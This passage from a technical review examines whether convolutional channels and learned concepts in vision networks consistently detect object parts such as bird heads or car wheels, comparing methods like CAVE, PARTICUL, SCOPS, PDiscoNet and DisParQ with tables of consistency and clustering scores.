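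The box has thousands of vectors, so Pham and colleagues cluster them into about 20 concepts per class. To classify a new photograph, the network matches the features at each position to the most similar concept and adds up the similarities for each class. Classification doesn't require the pose.

The consistency test calculates how much each concept relied on each pixel and projects those amounts onto the faces of a 3D model of the object. For each pair of photographs, it adds up the absolute differences between the amounts on each face, then averages these sums over the pairs. The result is 0 if the concept always falls on the same faces in the same proportions, and 2 if it never falls on the same face in any two photographs.

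For example, suppose 0.8 of a concept's relevance falls on a front wheel and 0.2 on the bumper in one photograph, and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The difference is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If all the relevance falls on the boot in a third photograph, the difference from either of the others is 2.

This test handles changes of viewpoint better than location instability does, because it compares places on the object instead of distances in the photograph. It is also very strict. A channel that found the nearest wheel in every photograph would score badly, because the left and right wheels are different faces of the model.

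| Method | 3D inconsistency (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| CAVE | 1.053 |
| ICE | 1.253 |
| CRAFT | 1.302 |
| PCX | 1.322 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 1.332 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 1.469 |
| TesNet | 1.472 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 1.489 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.490 |
| MCD | 1.508 |

ICE, CRAFT, PCX and MCD extract concepts from an already trained network, while the other methods build concepts into the classifier. If the relevance in each photograph adds up to 1, a score of 1.053 means that two photographs share about 47 per cent of their relevance on average. For ProtoPNet, they share about 25 per cent. So even with pose labels, more than half of a typical concept's relevance moves to other faces, although some of this must happen when the relevant side is out of view.

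CAVE had the best average but was best in only seven of the 12 classes. PIP-Net did better than CAVE on cars (1.041 against 1.230), as did PCX on bicycles (1.079 against 1.434). CAVE's concepts also spread over the labelled parts more than those of several other methods, though Pham and colleagues point out that a concept for a whole wheel scores worse if the dataset labels the rim and tyre separately.

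The comparison favours CAVE because the other methods had no pose labels and mostly used smaller images. CAVE classified 99.4 per cent of PASCAL3D+ photographs correctly, against 98.1 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. NOVUM is a fairer comparison, because CAVE was built from this 3D classifier by replacing thousands of vectors with a few concepts. The change lowered accuracy only from 99.5 to 99.4 per cent on clear photographs, but from 59.2 to 54.7 per cent when 60 to 80 per cent of the object was hidden.

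### What trained consistency says about ordinary channels

Special training can make channels more consistent, but the ordinary networks in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that most channels don't keep to one part without it. If most already had, the mask could hardly have reduced the channels' average instability by a third. A few channels could still have been good part detectors, so this result is compatible with the small share of part channels that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found in AlexNet.

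Even ordinary training can make channels somewhat more stable. On the Caltech birds, adding an ordinary layer to AlexNet, with no mask or extra loss, reduced instability from 0.150 to 0.118. The interpretable version of the layer reduced it to 0.070, so the ordinary layer achieved two fifths of that reduction. In VGG-16, it achieved two thirds of the interpretable layer's reduction. The ordinary layer was trained only to separate birds from other photographs, so a narrow task may itself make channels respond more consistently to particular parts, or at least to particular positions in the crop.

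*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* provides better evidence that ordinary networks contain consistent representations. Its method extracts prototypes from a network trained only to classify, by breaking down the weights of the final classification layer. On four networks, including two ResNets, these prototypes scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on consistency than those from earlier designs with special training. But each prototype can combine many channels, so the result doesn't show that any single channel is consistent.

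## Can object parts be discovered from channels without part labels?

Researchers can find part-like regions that recur across photographs without using part labels, although these regions match named parts only roughly. The earliest methods relied on single channels. This can work even if most channels don't detect parts, because a method needs only a few that do. Later methods group channels or learn new combinations of them, and add constraints that ordinary training doesn't use.

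### One position from each channel

Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for bird parts in a network with AlexNet's design trained on ImageNet. They treated each of the 256 channels after the last pooling layer as a possible part detector. Each channel's map is only 6 by 6, too coarse to locate a beak, so they calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the sum of the map's 36 values. This gave them a gradient map as detailed as the photograph. To get a single position, they fitted two bell-shaped clusters to the pixels, weighting each pixel by the size of its gradient, and took the centre of the more prominent cluster.

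In one version, they used the part labels of the Caltech birds to choose channels. For each labelled part, they kept the channel whose positions had the smallest total squared distance from the labels over the training photographs. On new photographs, the chosen channels had an average error of 0.17 of the diagonal of the box around the bird, or 0.16 if the search stayed inside the box. An earlier method that copied part positions from similar training photographs had an error of 0.18. Training the network only on the birds, instead of on a larger and more varied set of images, raised the channels' error to 0.36.

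An average of 0.16 sounds like decent part detection, but the 15 parts share only five channels:

| Channel | Parts it was chosen for | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat, breast | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| 171 | Belly, both legs | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 73 | Both wings | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| 6 | Back | 0.17 |
| 54 | Tail | 0.33 |

Channel 208 gives one position per photograph, so the same point is used as the location of the beak, the breast and both eyes. It locates the head and throat area fairly well but doesn't distinguish a beak from a nape. Channel 54 rarely locates tails.

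The other version needs only a bounding box around each bird in the training photographs. Simon and colleagues kept either the channels whose positions fell inside the box most often or those whose positions had the smallest total distance outside it. Both rules pick channels that follow the bird, but a channel that alternated between the head and the tail would also get a perfect score.

They tested the chosen channels by cutting out a patch around each position and using the patches to recognise the species. Accuracy was 41.6 per cent without parts, 51.9 per cent with the counting rule, 53.8 per cent with the distance rule and 60.2 per cent with the channels chosen from part labels. Using the true part positions instead of the channels' positions raised the last figure only to 60.6 per cent, even though the channel's position for the tail was off by a third of the diagonal. Each patch covered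 a tenth of the photograph, so it often contained the part anyway. Recognition accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how precisely a channel locates a part, and much of the later evidence is recognition accuracy.

### Channels that keep their distance from one another

A year later, Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, dropped the bounding boxes as well. They reasoned that if two channels respond to two parts of the same animal, their peaks should keep roughly the same relative positions across photographs, while the peaks of a channel that responds to leaves or grass will vary widely in position.

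Each channel's position μ is now simply the pixel with the largest gradient. Each photograph i has an unknown reference point a, called the root, and each channel p has a fixed offset d from the root. The method looks for the set of channels, roots and offsets that minimises

Σ ‖μ(i, p) − a(i) − d(p)‖², over all photographs i and selected channels p.

Photographs in which a channel's gradient map is zero everywhere don't count towards its error. The algorithm starts with every root at the centre of its photograph. It then repeatedly updates the offsets, the selection and the roots, one at a time, while holding the other two fixed.

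Here are invented horizontal positions for four channels in three photographs of dogs, each 100 pixels wide. The task is to select two channels.

| Channel | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Error with roots at the centre | Error after moving the roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 35 | 450 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 55 | 450 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 62 | 43 | 518 | 8 |
| D | 80 | 10 | 60 | 2,600 | 5,150 |

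With all the roots at 50, channel A's positions relative to them are −30, 0 and −15. Its offset is the average, −15, and its error is 15² + 15² + 0² = 450. The algorithm selects channels A and B because they have the lowest errors. In photograph 1, A gives a root position of 20 + 15 = 35, and B, whose offset is 5, gives 40 − 5 = 35, so the root moves to 35. The other two roots move to 65 and 50. Relative to the new roots, A and B each have the same position in every photograph. Channel C's position is nearly constant, so it would be the next choice, while D fits even worse than before.

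If a dog faced the other way, A would be to the right of B and both would have large errors. Simon and Rodner therefore give each class five views, each with its own ten channels and offsets, and assign every photograph to the view that fits it best. They run the procedure from five starting points and keep the best result.

The test can accept channels that follow no part. A channel that peaked in the middle of every photograph would have an error of zero at the first step, and a channel that responds to grass could also pass if grass ran along the bottom of every photograph. The Caltech birds also have only about 30 training photographs per species, or about six per view. With hundreds of channels, some will probably look consistent across six photographs by chance. Simon and Rodner reduce this problem by using the ten channels selected in the most photographs for the final classification.

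They report no distances between the selected positions and labelled parts, only recognition accuracy, in per cent:

| Photographs and network | No parts | Random channels | Selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech birds, AlexNet | 52.2 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| Caltech birds, VGG-19 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Dog breeds, AlexNet | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs, AlexNet | 78.6 | 82.7 | 85.2 |
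| 256 everyday categories, AlexNet | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Selected channels beat random ones in every row, but random channels already provide half of the gain on the birds with AlexNet and more than four fifths of it with VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Extra close-up patches evidently help whether or not they show a consistent part. (On the birds, some of the gain may also come from an estimated bounding box, which the versions with parts use and the version without them doesn't.)

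Another experiment gives better evidence that the selected channels at least follow the bird. Simon and Rodner generated many candidate boxes in each photograph, kept those that contained at least three of the five best-fitting channel positions, and trained AlexNet further on the contents. It reached 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent after training on manually cropped birds and 66.1 per cent after training on whole photographs.

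### Why a few good channels are enough

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted only about 18 channels in AlexNet's fifth layer that respond to a recognisable part in a given class. But Simon and Rodner's method needs only ten channels per view and discards the rest.

Their criterion is also less strict than a test against named parts. A channel that always responds to the place where the wing meets the back matches no part label, but the algorithm can still use it because its offset is steady. A misplaced peak in one photograph also has a limited effect. With ten selected channels, a single peak 50 pixels from its usual place moves the root by only 5 pixels.

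The selected channels are not necessarily good part detectors by the stricter tests. The selection uses only each channel's peak in each photograph, so it ignores any weaker responses to other things, which a test of average precision would penalise. Simon and Rodner name the assumption that one channel corresponds to one part as a limitation, and suggest combining channels.

### Groups and weighted sums of channels

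Xiao and colleagues had already combined channels in 2015 by clustering those of the last convolutional layers into groups. They used each group's activation to cut out a patch for the object or one of its parts. Simon and Rodner quote results for this method of 69.7 per cent on the birds with AlexNet, slightly above the result from their own single channels, and 77.9 per cent with VGG-19, somewhat below it. Xiao and colleagues also used many more photographs of birds, so these results show no clear advantage for grouping.

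MA-CNN, a 2017 network for telling similar categories apart, records where each channel peaks in every training photograph and groups channels that tend to peak in the same places. It then learns how much weight each channel should have in each group and trains the whole network further to classify. With VGG-19 it reached 86.5 per cent accuracy on the birds, compared with 83.3 per cent for the ordinary network. Grouping helps if the channels peak in the wrong place in different photographs, since the others can outweigh one stray peak. But if two channels' peaks both move from the head to the tail in the same photographs, the channels would end up in the same group, and the group's peak would move too.

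Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022), in *PARTICUL*, skip the grouping and learn the weights directly. Each of their detectors is a weighted sum of the channels in the last layer of a VGG-19, which is left unchanged. The detector's map is rescaled so that its values add up to 1. Two rules guide the learning, neither of which uses any labels:

- **Locality** rewards a detector for concentrating its map in one block of 3 by 3 positions in every photograph.
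- **Unicity** penalises any position where the detectors' values add up to more than 1. If two detectors both have 0.8 at the same position, the sum is 1.6 and the penalty is 0.6.

Without unicity, every detector trained on the birds converged on the head, whereas with it, six detectors mostly responded to different places. On average, 87 per cent of each detector's map was its own contribution, compared with the 17 per cent that complete overlap would give.

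Neither rule compares what the detector finds in different photographs. PARTICUL relies on the fixed weights to pick out the same part each time, so, as with the interpretable CNN, the single compact peak could still fall on different parts in different photographs. The evidence for consistency is mostly pictures, plus one check on a detector that seemed to respond to legs. Its peak was generally lower in 2,080 photographs whose annotations indicate that the legs are hidden, and in some of those the detector had found legs that the annotators missed. A classifier that used only ten PARTICUL detectors scored 82.3 per cent on the birds, one percentage point below the ordinary VGG-19.

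### What ties a region to the same part in every photograph

*Deep feature factorization* (DFF), a 2018 method by Collins and colleagues, links photographs by describing all of them with the same few patterns of channel values. If V lists the channel values at every position in a whole collection of photographs, DFF looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, such that

V ≈ R × W

Each row of W is a pattern over the channels, and R records how strongly each pattern is present at each position. With four patterns, every photograph gets four maps. The method assumes that the patterns that best rebuild the features are parts, but a common texture or background could rebuild them just as well. Wang and colleagues' visual concepts use a similar idea, but there are about 200 per class, so they tend to cover smaller pieces.

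Hung, Jampani and colleagues turned this into a network that can be applied to one photograph at a time. Their 2019 method, *SCOPS*, trains the network to divide each photograph into K regions and a background. One loss penalizes differences between the VGG-19 features at each position and the pattern for its region, which is the same in all the photographs. Other losses keep each region compact, keep the patterns distinct, and discourage regions in the background. Another, the *equivariance* loss, penalizes regions that don't move with the image when it is shifted, rotated or rescaled.

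The equivariance loss compares a photograph only with an altered copy of itself, so it can't ensure that region 2 is the head in photographs of two different birds. The shared patterns have to provide that consistency. Hung and colleagues tested each loss on photographs of faces by predicting the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth from the centres of eight regions. The average error was 15.0 per cent of the distance between the eyes with all the losses, 18.6 per cent without equivariance and 28.5 per cent without the shared patterns, compared with 31.3 per cent for DFF.

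Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, showed that this sort of test is misleading. On the Caltech birds, they predicted all the labelled points from the true position of the throat alone and got an error of 12.1, slightly lower than the 12.6 for SCOPS. A method that found the throat and produced three meaningless regions could therefore have beaten SCOPS.

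They proposed two other scores. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much you can tell about the labelled part at a point from the region there, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything). The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) measures how well the regions and the labels agree on which pairs of labelled points belong together, and agreement at the level expected by chance scores zero. Both scores pool the points from all the photographs, so a method scores well only if the same region covers the same part across photographs.

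Their own method adds a *contrastive loss*, which links different photographs directly. It requires the average feature of region 2 in one photograph to be more similar to the average feature of region 2 in another photograph than to those of the other regions. The method also requires the features within each region to be similar and its pixels to have roughly one colour. The colour requirement sharpens the boundaries but is a questionable assumption for a striped animal or a wheel.

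NMI was 46.0 when measured only on points on the bird. It fell to 41.3 without the contrastive loss and to 29.7 without the requirement that features within a region be similar. One likely reason that removing the contrastive loss had a smaller effect is that VGG-19's features for two birds' heads are already fairly similar, so a network that groups similar features will mostly label both heads the same way even without that loss.

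As a simple baseline, Choudhury and colleagues used k-means to group the VGG-19 features of each PASCAL-Part class into four clusters. The clusters had a higher NMI than SCOPS and DFF in all ten classes tested, and their own method beat k-means in only eight. The comparison with SCOPS and DFF isn't quite fair, because k-means received only the object's pixels while the other two had to find the object themselves. Still, much of the consistency seems to come from the pattern of values across channels in an ordinary network, without an added loss.

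van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *PDiscoNet*, use class labels instead of outlines of the object. A ResNet-101 divides each photograph into regions by comparing the features at every position with K learned prototypes, and has to recognise the species from the regions' average features. During training, they drop whole regions at random, so that the classifier can't rely on the head alone. Other losses keep the regions compact, different from one another and equivariant, and require each one to appear somewhere in every batch of photographs. The link between photographs comes from the shared prototypes, and from the classifier, which works better if each region carries the same kind of information every time.

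The following scores are for the Caltech birds. "DINO clusters" come from a method that clusters the features of DINO, a transformer trained without labels.

| Method | Regions | Help in training, besides the pretrained network | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFF | 4 | None | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| SCOPS | 4 | Automatic estimate of the foreground | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Contrastive reconstruction | 4 | Outlines of the birds | 43.5 | 19.6 |
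| DINO clusters | 4 | None | 31.2 | 11.2 |
| PDiscoNet | 4 | Species labels | 37.8 | 15.3 |
| DINO clusters | 16 | None | 50.6 | 26.1 |
| PDiscoNet | 16 | Species labels | 56.9 | 38.1 |

PDiscoNet scores best, but only with 16 regions. With four, the method of Choudhury and colleagues does better, helped by the outlines. More regions can match the 15 labelled points more finely, so it is fair to compare only methods with the same number of regions. Among the methods with 16, PDiscoNet scores considerably higher than the DINO clusters. It also classified 87.5 per cent of the birds correctly, two percentage points more than an ordinary ResNet-101.

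On PartImageNet, whose classes range from snakes to cars, PDiscoNet's best NMI was 41.5 and its ARI only 14.2, with 50 regions. One region covered the heads of mammals and birds, and another the heads of reptiles and amphibians. Finding parts in one kind of animal is much easier than finding a set of parts that works for every kind of object.

### A shared vocabulary of parts

DisParQ, which Pardyl and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed for that harder task and uses no class labels, outlines or text. It learns its concepts from the features of DINOv2, which stays unchanged, rather than from individual channels. It processes a photograph in four steps.

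1. It combines DINOv2's features from several layers, enlarges them to a finer grid, and compares the vector at each position with 1,024 learned prototypes. The prototypes compete at each position, and the nearest gets the largest share.
2. It averages each prototype's share over the photograph and keeps the 16 prototypes with the highest averages.
3. It assigns every position to the nearest of those 16, which divides the photograph into regions that don't overlap.
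4. For each region, it records how the average feature differs from the prototype, using a small set of learned codes. The prototype might stand for "wheel" and the code for the type of wheel.

A decoder then has to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole photograph from the regions, prototypes and codes alone. If these left out something important, the decoder's summary would be wrong, and training would adjust the prototypes. Without the codes, each variety of wheel would need its own prototype. Removing the codes lowers classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

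No loss directly requires a prototype to cover the same part in two different photographs. The correspondence between photographs comes from the shared vocabulary, as in DFF, and from DINOv2's tendency to give similar features to similar parts. Additional losses make the regions coherent and equivariant.

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ on PartImageNet with three sparse autoencoders (TopK SAE, PatchSAE and MSAE), with the text-based concepts of CFM, and with the first training stages of PIP-Net and ProtoQuant, which use no class labels. They allowed each method 16 concepts per photograph. All figures are percentages. They computed ARI after assigning each concept to its most common part, so their ARI scores are not comparable with PDiscoNet's.

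| Method | ARI | Consistency | Nearest region shows the same part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 24.5 | 12.4 | 31.6 |
| MSAE | 23.5 | 8.1 | 41.2 |
| PatchSAE | 34.9 | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| TopK SAE | 36.0 | 9.8 | 58.3 |
| PIP-Net, first stage | 34.3 | 10.2 | 66.6 |
| ProtoQuant, first stage | 56.3 | 7.3 | 79.2 |
| DisParQ | 62.3 | 16.3 | 79.7 |

DisParQ leads by a clear margin on consistency, the strict score that requires a single concept to match a part in all the photographs.

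The last column comes from a retrieval test. For each labelled part, Pardyl and colleagues took the mixture of concepts inside it and searched all the other photographs for the part with the most similar mixture. On the first result, DisParQ's lead over ProtoQuant was negligible. Over the full ranking, DisParQ's mean average precision was 30.5, against 27.0 for the best other label-free method and 45.9 for PDiscoFormer, a successor to PDiscoNet trained with class labels. So the nearest match is usually right, but many other examples of the part are far down the ranking.

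People also found DisParQ's concepts more consistent. In one study, 120 participants saw examples of a concept and had to pick the matching region in a new photograph from four options. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, where guessing would give 25 per cent. DisParQ achieves this with almost no loss of accuracy, scoring 83.2 per cent on ImageNet against 83.4 for DINOv2 itself.

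### When the head's features describe the wings

A region can lie exactly over a bird's head while the features inside it describe the whole bird. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, call this *metonymy*, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another closely connected with it.

To measure how local the features are, they divided photographs into parts, averaged a transformer's features over each part, and trained a simple classifier to predict attributes such as the colour of the bill. They then compared how well each attribute could be predicted from the part it belongs to and from other parts. The difference in mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the *part specificity*. If features were local, those from the head should predict the bill's colour much better than those from the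 wing.

With DINOv2, part specificity was very low, at 0.032 for the birds and 0.018 for a collection of faces. In the faces, the region around the mouth predicted mouth attributes barely better than other regions did.

Part of this could be real correlation, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test after blocking the exchange of information between parts in every layer of the transformer, so that the features for the head depended only on the patches of the head. Specificity rose to 0.062 for the birds and 0.265 for the faces. Correlation thus explains much of the result for birds but very little of it for faces. Across the seven transformers they could test both ways, blocking the exchange multiplied specificity by 1.2 to 3.7 for birds and by about 4 to 15 for faces.

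For part discovery, a region's outline and its content therefore need separate tests. If the goal is only to locate the head, leakage from other parts does no harm as long as the outline is right. Leakage matters if the regions are supposed to explain a classification. Pardyl and colleagues, for example, remove one DisParQ concept at a time and measure how far the score for the predicted class falls. If the code for the wing region also carries information about the head, part of the fall attributed to the wing is due to the head.

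Leakage can also make the outlines inaccurate. Training a network to predict the colour of the bill from a discovered region does little to make the region cover the bill, because a small patch elsewhere on the bird is enough to predict the colour.

Aniraj and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. One transformer divides the photograph into regions, and a second processes each region without information from the others. Training adjusts both, so a region that leaves out the bill now leads to worse predictions of the bill's colour. The masks in the second stage must be strictly on or off. With soft masks, which let a little information through, ARI on the birds was 41.9, lower than the 50.3 of the single-stage version. With strict masks and a training rule that still lets the regions grow, it was 73.9. On the faces, ARI rose from 49.5 to 97.5.

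These gains still relied on some part information. Training used attribute labels such as "has a black bill", which name parts without locating them, and the evaluation merged the labelled points into groups that match those attributes. The two-stage model is also about half as fast, and its predictions from strictly local features are worse for faces, with a mean average precision of 63.5 against 72.0 for the single-stage version. Adding the first stage's predictions to the second's raised this to 73.9, but the first stage's features leak, so the combined prediction no longer depends only on the right parts.

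Aniraj and colleagues tested only transformers, in which every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onward. It is unknown whether convolutional networks leak as much information into a region's features. van der Klis and colleagues warned that the large receptive fields of PDiscoNet's ResNet could let in information from neighbouring parts and the background, but they didn't measure this. Choudhury and colleagues saw a related effect in VGG-19, where clusters sometimes followed the boundaries between parts instead of the parts.

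How much information from outside a part leaks into its features in a convolutional network probably depends on the distance from the part and the network's depth. A value in AlexNet's fifth layer draws mostly on an area about 70 pixels across, so the features for a head may include the neck but should contain little about a distant tail. In a deep ResNet, the theoretical receptive field covers the whole photograph, so much more could leak. Researchers could test either network by covering everything outside a part in the input photograph and comparing the resulting features with those from the complete photograph, although the edge of the cover would add a contour that the network might respond to.
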